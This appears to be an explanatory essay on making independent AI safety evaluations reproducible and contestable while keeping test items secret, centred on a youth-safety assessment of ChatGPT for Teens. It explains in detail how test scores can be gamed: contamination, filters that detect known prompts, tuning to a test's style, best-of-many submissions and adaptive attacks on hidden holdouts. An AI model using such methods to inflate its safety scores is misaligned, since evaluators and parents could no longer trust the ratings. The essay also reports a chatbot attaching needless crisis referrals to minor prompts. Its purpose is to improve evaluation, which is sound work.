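# Making independent AI safety evaluations reproducible and contestable without exposing test items

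## Outside safety tests of AI products and why their questions are kept secret

An outside safety test of an AI product is run by an organisation that did not build the product. This organisation, the evaluator, sends the product many questions or scripted conversations, judges the answers against a standard and publishes a rating. Without such tests, the public has only the word of the developer, the company that makes the product. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an early account of government testing by the UK AI Security Institute, lists an independent check on companies' claims about capability and safety as the first benefit. The institute thought the science was too young for a test to certify a system as safe, so a good rating is evidence of safety but not proof.

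Government institutes, industry associations and consumer groups all run tests of this kind. The American advocacy group Common Sense Media set up a Youth AI Safety Institute, modeled on independent crash-test ratings, to test the AI products that children and teenagers use.

### How a test runs

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) assesses the version of OpenAI's chatbot that 13- to 17-year-olds receive, and it is a useful example because it is detailed. An evaluator begins by writing items, each of which is a test question, prompt or scripted conversation together with the rule for scoring the answer. A message from a teenager who has not slept for three days can't serve as an item until someone decides what a good reply must contain. The mental-health part of the assessment had 390 different prompts, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance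 that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. All the items an evaluator holds make up its item bank, and a single test may use all or part of it.

Testers then send the prompts to the product. Here they opened accounts with a stated age of 13, linked them to a parent's account, kept the default settings and typed as a teenager might. Because chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute often send a prompt several times, according to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

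The grader, a person or model, then decides whether each answer passes. The institute's testers noted whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged a talk with a trusted adult. A panel of clinicians separately scored the quality of the replies. Larger tests usually use software for grading. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons. A group of specially trained language models grades the answers, and people rate a small share of them as a check.

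Human and model graders can both be wrong. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends comparing a model grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Human verdicts need checking too, but the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that it did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another when rating ChatGPT for Teens.

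Last, the evaluator turns scores into a rating. After the launch of the teen version, 74% of replies to the 201 crisis prompts offered a hotline, a professional or a medical resource, compared with 77% before it. The Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is 95%. ChatGPT fell below that minimum on three of the five severe harms in the assessment, and the product received the worst of five possible ratings, "Unacceptable". The rating was not calculated by a formula. The institute describes its ratings as the judgement of its researchers and advisers, and a severe harm that occurs often enough outweighs good performance elsewhere. A developer can therefore dispute the marking of single answers or the way those marks were turned into a rating. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the testing does not reflect how its safeguards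 work in practice.

### The model and the deployed product

A chatbot is built around a model, a trained network that turns one piece of text into another. Users interact with the model only as part of a deployed product, which also includes settings, filters, account rules and an interface.

Testing the model is much easier than testing the product. Most developers sell access through an API, which lets one program send text to another, and a script can send thousands of prompts through it. Torney writes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most evaluations work this way and therefore often miss the parts that make the product what it is, including the developer's standing instructions placed before every conversation, the classifiers that watch for dangerous content, the crisis-intervention steps, the memory of earlier chats, and the age and parental settings. The result can be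 a score for a version of the product "no teen has ever used".

ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI switches it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. One of its advertised protections is an alert to a parent when a teenager's conversation turns dangerous. An evaluator who tested only the model could learn nothing about these alerts, because they exist only when a parent's account is linked to a teenager's.

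Realistic testing takes a lot of work, though. Sign-up steps and limits on automated use force testers to work largely by hand, and Torney estimates that a full assessment takes weeks, by which time the product may have changed. Anyone repeating the test would also have to match more conditions: the age on the account, the payment tier, the links to other accounts, how long the account has existed, and the date. Official guidance is of limited help because the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated evaluations of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards and measurements of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, so it largely excludes a consumer group's test of crisis replies.

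### Why evaluators hide the questions

Once a test matters, its questions become useful to the company that has to pass it, and this can make the score unreliable in two ways.

Contamination means that test items reach a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, which includes published tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recall an early warning: GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved all ten older problems from a programming-contest site but none of ten recent ones. The older problems had been online long enough that the model could have memorised the answers, possibly without anyone intending it.

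Gaming a test means raising the score without improving what the test is meant to measure. A developer could do this through training, but an easier way would be to add a filter that recognises the wording of known test prompts and returns a prepared answer. The Youth AI Safety Institute sometimes uses open benchmarks and lists gaming as a limit of them, because a company can improve its performance without removing the underlying harm.

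Evaluators usually keep a set of test items from developers, called a held-out set, so that developers cannot train or tune a product on them. MLCommons divides its prompts into a hidden set and a practice set, so that developers can learn the form of the test without seeing the hidden prompts. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme from 2026, developers can volunteer their models to be scored on data they have not seen.

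Test questions for a commercial chatbot are never completely secret, because the evaluator must send the system every prompt in full. Truong and colleagues point out that each prompt can end up in the developer's logs and from there in later training data. The AI Security Institute therefore wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests. A consumer group posing as an ordinary teenager can hardly ask for such a guarantee without revealing that it is running a test.

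Hiding the items also does not stop crude strategies that work without knowledge of them. A product that attached a hotline number to every reply would score very well on any test made up only of crisis prompts. Evaluators have to address this in the test design, which covers what the test measures, how they make the items, how graders score the answers and why the score supports the conclusion. The Youth AI Safety Institute included 189 mental-health prompts that did not warrant a crisis resource. ChatGPT supplied one anyway for 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The institute does not treat a single needless referral as a failure, but it warns that a teenager who keeps getting them over small matters may no longer read them when one is needed.

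### An invented test

An example helps show the drawback of secrecy. Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 private prompts, each from a user disclosing a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or an overdose an hour ago. The scoring rule for each prompt states what help a correct reply must offer, and a product must handle at least 95% of the prompts correctly to pass. A deployed chatbot handles 930 correctly, 20 too few, and the evaluator announces that it has failed. The announcement gives the 93% score, the pass mark and a general description of the test, but the prompts remain secret.

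The developer learns that its product failed 70 simulated users in crisis and wants to know which ones. The graders may have been too strict. If 20 of the 70 replies were acceptable, the score would rise to 950 and the product would pass instead of failing. But the developer cannot dispute the grading of replies it cannot identify. Its logs may well contain all 1,000 test conversations, but these are mixed in with every other user's, and the evaluator's grades are not in the logs.

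A university researcher with no stake in the matter instead wants to put the same 1,000 prompts to the same product and see whether she also gets about 930. Her result would help a parent decide whether to trust the rating.

Suppose the evaluator gives in and publishes the file. The developer's engineers write good answers to the 70 prompts, and the product scores 1,000 on the next test. But a user who describes the same overdose in other words still gets the same poor reply. The score is no longer evidence of how the product behaves, so the evaluator has to write 1,000 new prompts.

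Secrecy protects the score from gaming, but others seem to need the test items to repeat the evaluation, and the developer seems to need them to exercise its right of reply. The evaluator could lend the items to a researcher under a promise of confidentiality and accept a somewhat greater risk of a leak. It has far less room to share them with the developer, because the developer is the party it is hiding them from. The AI Security Institute faced a version of this problem and left it open, writing that it still had to find out how much to share with companies so that they trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology".

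Truong and colleagues argue that an evaluator can keep the content of a test private while publishing its design, and that the public design can give people much of the reason they need to trust the test. This division helps the researcher more than the developer, however. They count the answer keys and the rule for matching an answer to the key as private content, and a company with 70 failures to explain would ask for those first.

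### Reproducible and contestable

The researcher wants the result to be reproducible, meaning that someone other than the evaluator can repeat the test on the same product, with the same or equivalent items, and reach the same verdict. The developer wants the result to be contestable, meaning that the developer can learn enough about the grounds for it to raise a specific objection, and the evaluator must change the result if the objection holds.

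A result can be reproducible without being contestable. Suppose the evaluator lends its file to a second laboratory, which runs the 1,000 prompts and also counts 930 correct replies. But the scoring rule fails every reply that does not contain a telephone number, including replies that tell someone who has taken an overdose to go to the nearest emergency department at once. Both laboratories applied the rule faithfully, so both wrongly failed those replies. The developer could have pointed out the mistake in an afternoon if someone had shown it the rule.

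The reverse also happens. The evaluator might show the developer the 70 failed conversations in confidence and hear its objections. The evaluator accepts five of them, corrects the score to 935 and upholds the fail. The developer has had a proper hearing, but it has meanwhile replaced the model behind the product, as developers do every few months or weeks, and the researcher who now runs the same prompts gets 960. She cannot tell from her score whether the evaluator miscounted or the chatbot improved, because the version that scored 935 is no longer available to test.

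## What developers dispute, and what has to be seen to settle it

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute had already spent five weeks sending test prompts to ChatGPT from teenagers' accounts, and they sent the same prompts again after the launch to see what had changed. On October 7 the Institute published its assessment and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the product was safe. OpenAI replied that the testing was flawed. Both sides explained their positions in public, so the dispute shows how much of a disagreement about a secret test depends on the material that was kept secret.

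### How the Institute tested

Under its published procedure, the Youth AI Safety Institute formally asks the company for information before testing and completes the evaluation whether or not the company answers. Researchers list the features they need to evaluate and write a test plan for the product, using expert advice, existing benchmarks and real conversations between children. After testing, the Institute shows its findings to the company, which may point out factual errors but cannot approve or edit the text. If the company changes the product before publication, the Institute notes the change. The procedure does not provide for a retest or an outside referee, so the Institute makes the final decision on any objection.

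OpenAI saw a draft of the ChatGPT for Teens assessment, and the Youth AI Safety Institute made the corrections it thought were justified. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. It named a hotline in 23% of its replies, down from 33% before the launch, and referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional in 58%, down from 68%. Clinicians who reviewed the replies still found much of the advice sound.

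The Institute ran a separate experiment on parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before starting a conversation. They played four invented teenagers, one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. Each conversation contained explicit disclosures and ran for a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour, to find out when an alert would go out. The testers received no alerts.

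Other tests did produce alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 mental-health prompts from one linked account over several weeks and received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from a different account and again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has accumulated, and that a teenager's first disclosure may go unreported however serious it is.

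### OpenAI's reply

Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, reports OpenAI's objections. The company said that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. It also said that some of the supposed failures were intended, and that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the test period.

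The linking objection became the main one. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before parental controls were active, "making their findings inaccurate". That conclusion is too broad, because a delay in parental alerts cannot explain why a chatbot left a hotline out of its reply.

In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), an OpenAI representative said the company checks a parent's identity when someone asks to link two accounts, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, the representative said, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

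According to an editorial note in the Institute's assessment, OpenAI said during its review of the draft that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The Institute rechecked its test accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation. Writing from the Institute's side, Fowler (2026) says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests and that failures also occurred "well beyond that window".

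### Did the alerts fail, or had they not started?

The accounts that produced alerts had a long history of sensitive conversations, unlike the new accounts, and their links to a parent were older. If OpenAI cannot send alerts in the first three hours after linking, the new accounts may have received none for that reason alone. The Institute's best evidence against this explanation is that new accounts with no history received no alerts even when their links were more than three hours old. But the Institute refers only to "some" accounts and "others" in its note, without giving numbers, and ten such accounts would be much stronger evidence than two.

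The Institute's dates also raise doubt about its claim that the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of testing behind them. It dates the first alert after the launch to August 28, only three days after the second round of testing began. Unless testers had used that account earlier, it had days of history at most.

Human review may also explain the missing alerts. According to OpenAI's help article *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out. Only OpenAI's records would show whether a reviewer read the test conversations and decided against an alert, or whether the conversations never reached a reviewer.

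A new experiment could separate most of these explanations. Testers could link new accounts to parents a week in advance, use half for homework and half for sensitive conversations, and then make the same crisis disclosure on all of them. If only the accounts with sensitive histories produced alerts, the Institute would be right that account history affects alerts. If all the accounts produced alerts, the linking delay would be the better explanation of the original result. Any competent group could write its own disclosures for this experiment without seeing the Institute's.

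If OpenAI's objection succeeded, the finding would still apply, but only to the first hours after a parent links the accounts. A parent who links them on the evening a child is in trouble faces the same delay as the testers did. The help article now warns that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available, and the Institute says OpenAI updated an article to mention the requirement after reviewing the draft.

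### Seven kinds of objection

The linking dispute is about how a test is set up. Developers can also object to other parts of a test, and the evidence needed depends on the objection.

| Objection | Evidence that settles it | Does it include the secret items? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong set-up | Account settings, and the times of linking and testing | No |
| Wrong version | Test dates and the developer's record of what each account received | No |
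| Wrong definition of failure | The scoring rule and the developer's public description of the feature | No |
| Faulty or unrealistic items | The items, or a fair sample of them | Yes |
| Wrong grading | The disputed replies, with their prompts and grades | Yes |
| Too few or unrepresentative items | The number of items on each topic, how the evaluator chose them, and what real users write | Usually not |
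| Biased evaluator | Funding, a dated test plan, and results for rival products | Usually not |

**Wrong set-up.** To settle the linking objection, someone has to compare when each link became active, which OpenAI knows, with when each conversation began and ended, which the Institute knows. These times are not test items, but to match them OpenAI would need the account names, which would let it look up the conversations, including the prompts. The Institute could limit this exposure by naming only the new accounts from the alert experiment, since it has already published descriptions of the four teenagers and some of their messages. Alternatively, both sides could give their records to an outsider.

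A developer can object that an evaluation tested the wrong version of its product. The Institute concedes that it cannot tell whether the changes it saw came from the teen settings or from an update to the underlying model between July and September. This weakens its claim that the launch made some things worse, but it has little effect on the overall rating, because crisis referral fell short of the Institute's standard both before and after the launch. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders in August but, according to the Institute, did not switch them on until September 10, so no earlier conversation could have triggered one. The version can also vary between accounts on the same day. During one test conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to compare two replies because she was "giving feedback on a new version".

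Dates alone can settle some objections. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's parental controls, in which the Family Online Safety Institute used a simulated teenager's account and found weaknesses in age checks, slow enforcement and exposure to risky content. If someone cited those results against ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI could reply that the test was done nine months before the product existed. Anyone could check that reply without seeing the test prompts. The results may still be good evidence about the controls in place in 2025.

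A developer may object that an evaluation used the wrong definition of failure. In ChatGPT, parents can set Study Hours, when new chats open in a tutoring mode meant to guide a student through homework rather than simply do it. Testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the tag "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI agrees that this is possible and says it meant Study Hours to be flexible. The Institute agrees that OpenAI's help pages describe the feature accurately, so the two disagree only about what a parent is entitled to expect. Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré (2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*) that parents who took the announcement at face value would think the chatbot wouldn't just do their child's homework for them. A reader can judge this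 by comparing the announcement with the Institute's criterion.

The dispute over age prediction is similar. OpenAI tries to detect teenagers who have registered as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults and repeatedly gave their age as 13, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. The company says it deliberately relies on several signals, may need up to two weeks and gives users some extra protection in the meantime. The test therefore lasted half as long as OpenAI says it may need. A longer test would show whether the system works by OpenAI's standard, but not whether two weeks is acceptable.

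Definitions can also change a score substantially. The share of replies that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% after the launch. The Institute recorded this but did not count a trusted adult as a crisis resource. If it had, ChatGPT would have missed at most 6% of the 201 prompts instead of 26%. The Institute's stricter definition is defensible because some teenagers have no safe adult to tell, and one of its own invented teenagers lives with an abusive father. A critic can work out the effect of this choice from the published percentages alone.

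**Faulty or unrealistic items.** A developer may object that a prompt is ambiguous or that no teenager would write it, but it would have to see the prompts to do so. None of OpenAI's reported objections concerns the wording of a particular prompt. The Institute printed some of its testers' messages, and they are plainly about a crisis. But examples chosen by the evaluator are weak evidence about the rest, since an evaluator would naturally print its best ones. A random sample would be more informative.

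A developer could object to some unrealistic features of the design without seeing any of the prompts. After the launch, one account sent 450 prompts about many different conditions, but few real teenagers disclose so many problems in a few weeks. ChatGPT could also remember earlier chats by default, so the earlier conversations may have affected the later replies.

To show that a grader misapplied a scoring rule to a particular reply, a developer needs the prompt, the reply and the grade. It can criticise the rule itself as soon as the evaluator publishes it. Figures on how often raters agree would be indirect evidence of grading errors, but the Institute has none. Without them, neither OpenAI nor a parent can tell whether other testers would have graded the replies similarly.

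**Too few or unrepresentative items.** The Institute found that ChatGPT named hotlines less often after the launch, while OpenAI said its larger dataset showed teenagers seeing more of them. Both can be true if OpenAI counted hotlines in total, because that number could rise as more teenagers used the product. Both can also be true if the two sides looked at different mixtures of topics, because the change varied by topic. The share of replies naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use but fell from 63% to 3% on prompts about depression.

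Suppose 100 real teenagers need help, 60 with substance use and 40 with depression. At the Institute's rates, ChatGPT would have named a hotline to about 28 of them before the launch and 36 after it. If 40 needed help with substance use and 60 with depression, the number would instead have fallen from about 39 to 25. The chatbot behaves the same way in both examples, so the results differ only because the mix of topics does.

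To settle the point, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crisis conversations in which it displayed a hotline, broken down by topic, and the Institute would have to publish the number of its prompts on each topic. Neither disclosure would reveal a prompt. At present, OpenAI's data is as hard for outsiders to check as the Institute's items. It also deserves no more trust for being larger, because size reduces the effect of chance on a score but does not correct a poor choice of what to count.

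**Biased evaluator.** Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology and also receives money from OpenAI, so a critic could suspect it of hostility or leniency. The Institute's record somewhat weakens the suspicion of hostility. Its researchers had already used the prompts before ChatGPT for Teens came out, so they could not have chosen them because the new version failed on them. It also published results in OpenAI's favour, including consistent refusals of sexual roleplay. A stronger check would be to run the same prompts on rival chatbots and see whether the evaluator applies the same standard to all of them. The Institute makes one such comparison, reporting that mental-health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, but these are specialised products, so the comparison is little guide to how it would treat another general chatbot.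 A critic would need to see the prompts only if the accusation were that the Institute wrote them to suit a particular product.

### Does secrecy rule out a fair reply?

A developer that receives a bad rating might argue that no secret test can be fair to it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A developer has a fair chance to reply only if it can see the evidence its objection depends on.
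2. Any objection that could change the result depends on the secret items.
3. The evaluator cannot show the developer the items without losing the protection that secrecy gives the test.

It follows that a developer never has a fair chance to reply while the items remain secret.

The first premise nearly follows from what it means to contest a result, although a developer might accept having someone it trusts examine the evidence instead. The third premise is true of items the evaluator plans to reuse, but it is much weaker for items the evaluator is about to retire, because disclosing those does little harm.

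The second premise is false as it stands. None of OpenAI's main objections requires the Institute to publish its prompts. The objection about linking could overturn the Institute's conclusion about parental alerts, and settling it requires times and account records. The objections about Study Hours and age prediction depend on what those features are supposed to do. To settle the dispute over the hotline figures, both sides would need to publish better statistics.

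A defender of the argument could answer that developers find their objections by examining the failures, which secrecy prevents. This is a good answer where the mistake lies in individual items or grades. In the invented test with 1,000 prompts, the developer had no way of suspecting that the graders had wrongly failed 20 replies. The answer is weaker for set-up and definitions, because there the developer often knows more than the evaluator. OpenAI knew about the linking delay from its own systems, while the Institute learned of it only after testing. Settling earlier when alerts begin to work could have prevented much of the dispute.

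The second premise is therefore true only of objections to particular items and grades. How much that matters depends on how close the product came to passing. In the invented test, the developer needed to overturn 20 of 70 failures, or 2 in every 7, and a moderately careless grader could have made that many mistakes. ChatGPT for Teens was further from passing. It offered some crisis resource on 88% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm that warranted one, and on 83% of those about eating disorders. If the Institute's 95% minimum applies to these figures, as it appears to, OpenAI would have to overturn 7 in every 12 failures on the first topic and 12 in every 17 on the second. It would also have to reach the minimum for psychosis and mania, the third severe harm on which ChatGPT fell short. That many errors would more likely come from a bad scoring rule than from occasional slips by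 the graders, and OpenAI can challenge the rule without seeing the prompts.

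## How hidden questions prevent gaming, and how the secrecy wears out

Hiding test questions makes it harder for a developer to dispute particular items and grades, so an evaluator needs a good reason to do it. The usual reason is that known questions are easy to game. But hiding them works much better against some kinds of gaming than others, and they do not stay hidden forever.

### Three ways to inflate a score

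The most direct way to game an evaluation is to train a model on the test items until it can recite the answers. A developer can also tune a product to the test, for example by training it on similar prompts, or test many versions in private and publish only the best result.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the first effect by training small language models from scratch on text that included from 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to almost the maximum.

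The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change brought the contaminated models' scores back to roughly zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on a slightly different problem.

The largest of these models was tiny by commercial standards, with 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Even the uncontaminated models solved almost none of the problems, so all the models may have been too weak to learn anything general from the leaked ones. The hundred copies also made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, a far larger share than one stray copy of a test on the web would.

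Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solutions. Even with a single copy of the test in the training text, almost every model did better on this measure than the researchers' fitted curve predicts for an uncontaminated model with unlimited computing power. Memorised answers became less reliable when the models chose their words more randomly. The scores of heavily contaminated models then fell by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for lightly contaminated ones.

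*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Models in two widely used families, Phi and Mistral, were up to 13% less accurate on the new problems.

The second and third methods work even when the test has no fixed questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type any prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from the site and compared them on ArenaHard, a separate test made of similar prompts. When the share of Chatbot Arena data in the training mixture went from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer can therefore tune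 a model to the style of a test without having the test.

The same researchers found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. The site let a few developers do this and publish only the score they preferred. The best of several scores is too high on average, because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

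These were single comparisons with margins of error of about 20 points or more, so they show that luck can move a model up the table but not how far it does so on average. The simulated gains are no more certain, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. But the basic effect is simple arithmetic and would apply equally to a safety test.

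Suppose a chatbot handles 93% of crisis prompts correctly and needs 95% to pass, and each attempt uses 1,000 newly drawn prompts. It would pass by luck about once in 170 attempts. A developer that tested 27 equally good versions and published only the best result would pass about 15% of the time.

Hiding the items prevents the first kind of gaming, weakens the second and does nothing about the third. Singh and colleagues would address the third by publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. Cruz and Aji would make each developer commit to one version before the test begins. An evaluator that tests a product already on sale is less exposed to this third kind, because the developer cannot withdraw a bad result.

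### Why an unpredictable test discourages gaming

Suppose an evaluator holds 20,000 prompts and draws 1,000 at random for each test. A developer obtains 70 prompts that its product fails and writes a good answer to each. If all 70 were certain to appear in the next test, these patches would raise the score by seven percentage points. With a random draw, only three or four will appear on average, raising the score by about a third of a point. Improving how the product handles crises in general would help whichever prompts were drawn.

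Economists have studied the same incentive in other settings. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they could not tell which part the examiners would test.

Their own model has an employer and a worker with two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier for him, but the employer does not. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay, the worker neglects the harder task. If the employer instead announces that chance will decide which task pays more, a cautious worker puts effort into both as insurance. In an AI test, the worker is the developer, and the two tasks might be improving replies about depression and improving replies about eating disorders. The developer knows which replies it can improve more easily.

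The uncertainty has a cost, because the worker has to be paid extra for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme does better if any one of three things is true:

- The worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The worker minds risk too little to spread his effort.
- The employer gains too little from having both tasks done.

The second condition may matter for large developers. A company with many products and plenty of money might accept the risk of one bad rating and keep improving whatever is cheapest.

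Openness can also be better when preparation is difficult. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing students with deterring drivers from speeding, and concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people who find learning difficult, because knowing the announced part is better than knowing nothing. Similarly, a small developer that could never prepare for every possible crisis might still prepare for ten that the evaluator named in advance. Announcing an exact requirement also makes sense when meeting it is the whole aim, such as when an evaluator wants parental alerts to arrive within an hour.

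A hidden standard can also mislead the people it applies to. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that keeps its rule for approving loans secret. The bank designs the rule to allow for applicants polishing their applications, and applicants guess the rule from their friends' results. Some good applicants guess wrongly and polish slightly too little, so the bank rejects people it would have accepted if they had known the rule.

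Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity. It is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, the bank should publish the rule. The difference can be negative, but they show that it can also be large even when the applicants' guess is nearly right, because many people adjust their applications to land close to the cutoff.

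Developers can also guess wrongly about what a hidden test rewards. A developer who believes it rewards hotline numbers might add one to every reply, when the evaluator wanted the model to send users who had taken an overdose straight to hospital. This is a reason to publish the marking standard and hide only the prompts, and it counts against Truong and colleagues' advice to keep the marking rule private too.

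### How the secret leaks

A developer's promise not to log test prompts only partly protects them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep that promise, and that prompts could still slip into later training data by mistake. They also tried secure enclaves, which are meant to keep the developer from seeing the prompts at all.

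A developer that enters more models in a test also collects more of its prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants on Chatbot Arena instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Published scores leak information as well. In a contest with hidden answers to yes-or-no questions, a contestant could submit her guesses, change one and submit again. She would learn the right answer to that question from whether her score rose or fell. By repeating this for every question, she could reach a perfect score without understanding any of them.

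Hidden data used for scoring is called a holdout, and the difficulty of using it again and again is the reusable-holdout problem. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a quicker attack than changing one guess at a time:

1. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses.
2. She keeps the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, she takes the majority answer among the lists she kept.

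Most of the lists she keeps agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest in which 4,000 of the 12,000 questions counted towards the public score. The combined list beat chance on those 4,000 but not on the other 8,000. The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions behind the score. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions would raise the public score in this contest from 50% to about 61%.

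### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt propose a rule, the Ladder, that limits what the contestant can learn. The organiser chooses a margin and compares each new submission's score with the contestant's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the contestant sees her old best score.

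With a margin of one percentage point and a best score so far of 80%, a submission that scores 82.3% gets the answer 82%. Submissions that score 80.4% and 62% both get the answer 80%. Changing one guess out of 4,000 moves the score by 0.025 percentage points, so the contestant learns nothing from it.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of the contest. If the margin is η, written as a fraction, the published score can rise only about 1/η times, however many submissions the contestant makes. All the other replies repeat the old score. Her later submissions can therefore depend on the hidden answers in only a limited number of ways, and ordinary statistics can cover all of them at once. With a well-chosen margin, the published score is very likely to differ from the true best score by no more than a constant times

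(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The true best score is what the contestant's best submission would get on an unlimited supply of new questions. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so even a thousandfold increase adds little to the error. The cube root reflects a trade-off, because a smaller margin gives a more precise score but allows more published improvements, each of which reveals something about the hidden questions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times (log(k) / n)^(1/2).

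For a test of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak. With ten submissions, Blum and Hardt's full formula allows an error of about 30 percentage points at 95% confidence for a test of 1,000 questions, and about 13 for one of 12,000. These are worst cases, and the rule did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets the margin automatically, and even an attack adapted to it gained very little. When they used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition site Kaggle, the ranking hardly changed.

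A contestant can get round the limit by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the organiser needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

A safety evaluator could not use the Ladder as it stands, because the published score would stay at its previous best even if an update made a chatbot worse. The evaluator could still borrow the Ladder's idea of publishing less precise results, such as a grade instead of a percentage, but then the developer would have less information to support an objection.

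Most consumer tests leak much more through their prompts than through their scores. A count of correct replies out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, or about ten bits of information, while the developer's computers receive the full text of all 1,000 prompts.

### How evaluators look after hidden items

MLCommons prepared for leaks in AILuminate, its safety benchmark, by having suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. That was enough to fill both a practice set and a hidden set. MLCommons says each set has 12,000 prompts per language. At launch, it released a tenth of the practice set openly and offered the rest on request.

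Developers can also take an online practice test, marked by the same private grader as the official one. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the practice prompts as a random selection of about half the full set, and developers are not allowed to publish the results under the MLCommons name. The practice test helps developers prepare but may weaken the secrecy. If the selection includes official prompts, each practice run sends some of them to the developer and returns a score, which is the situation Blum and Hardt warn about.

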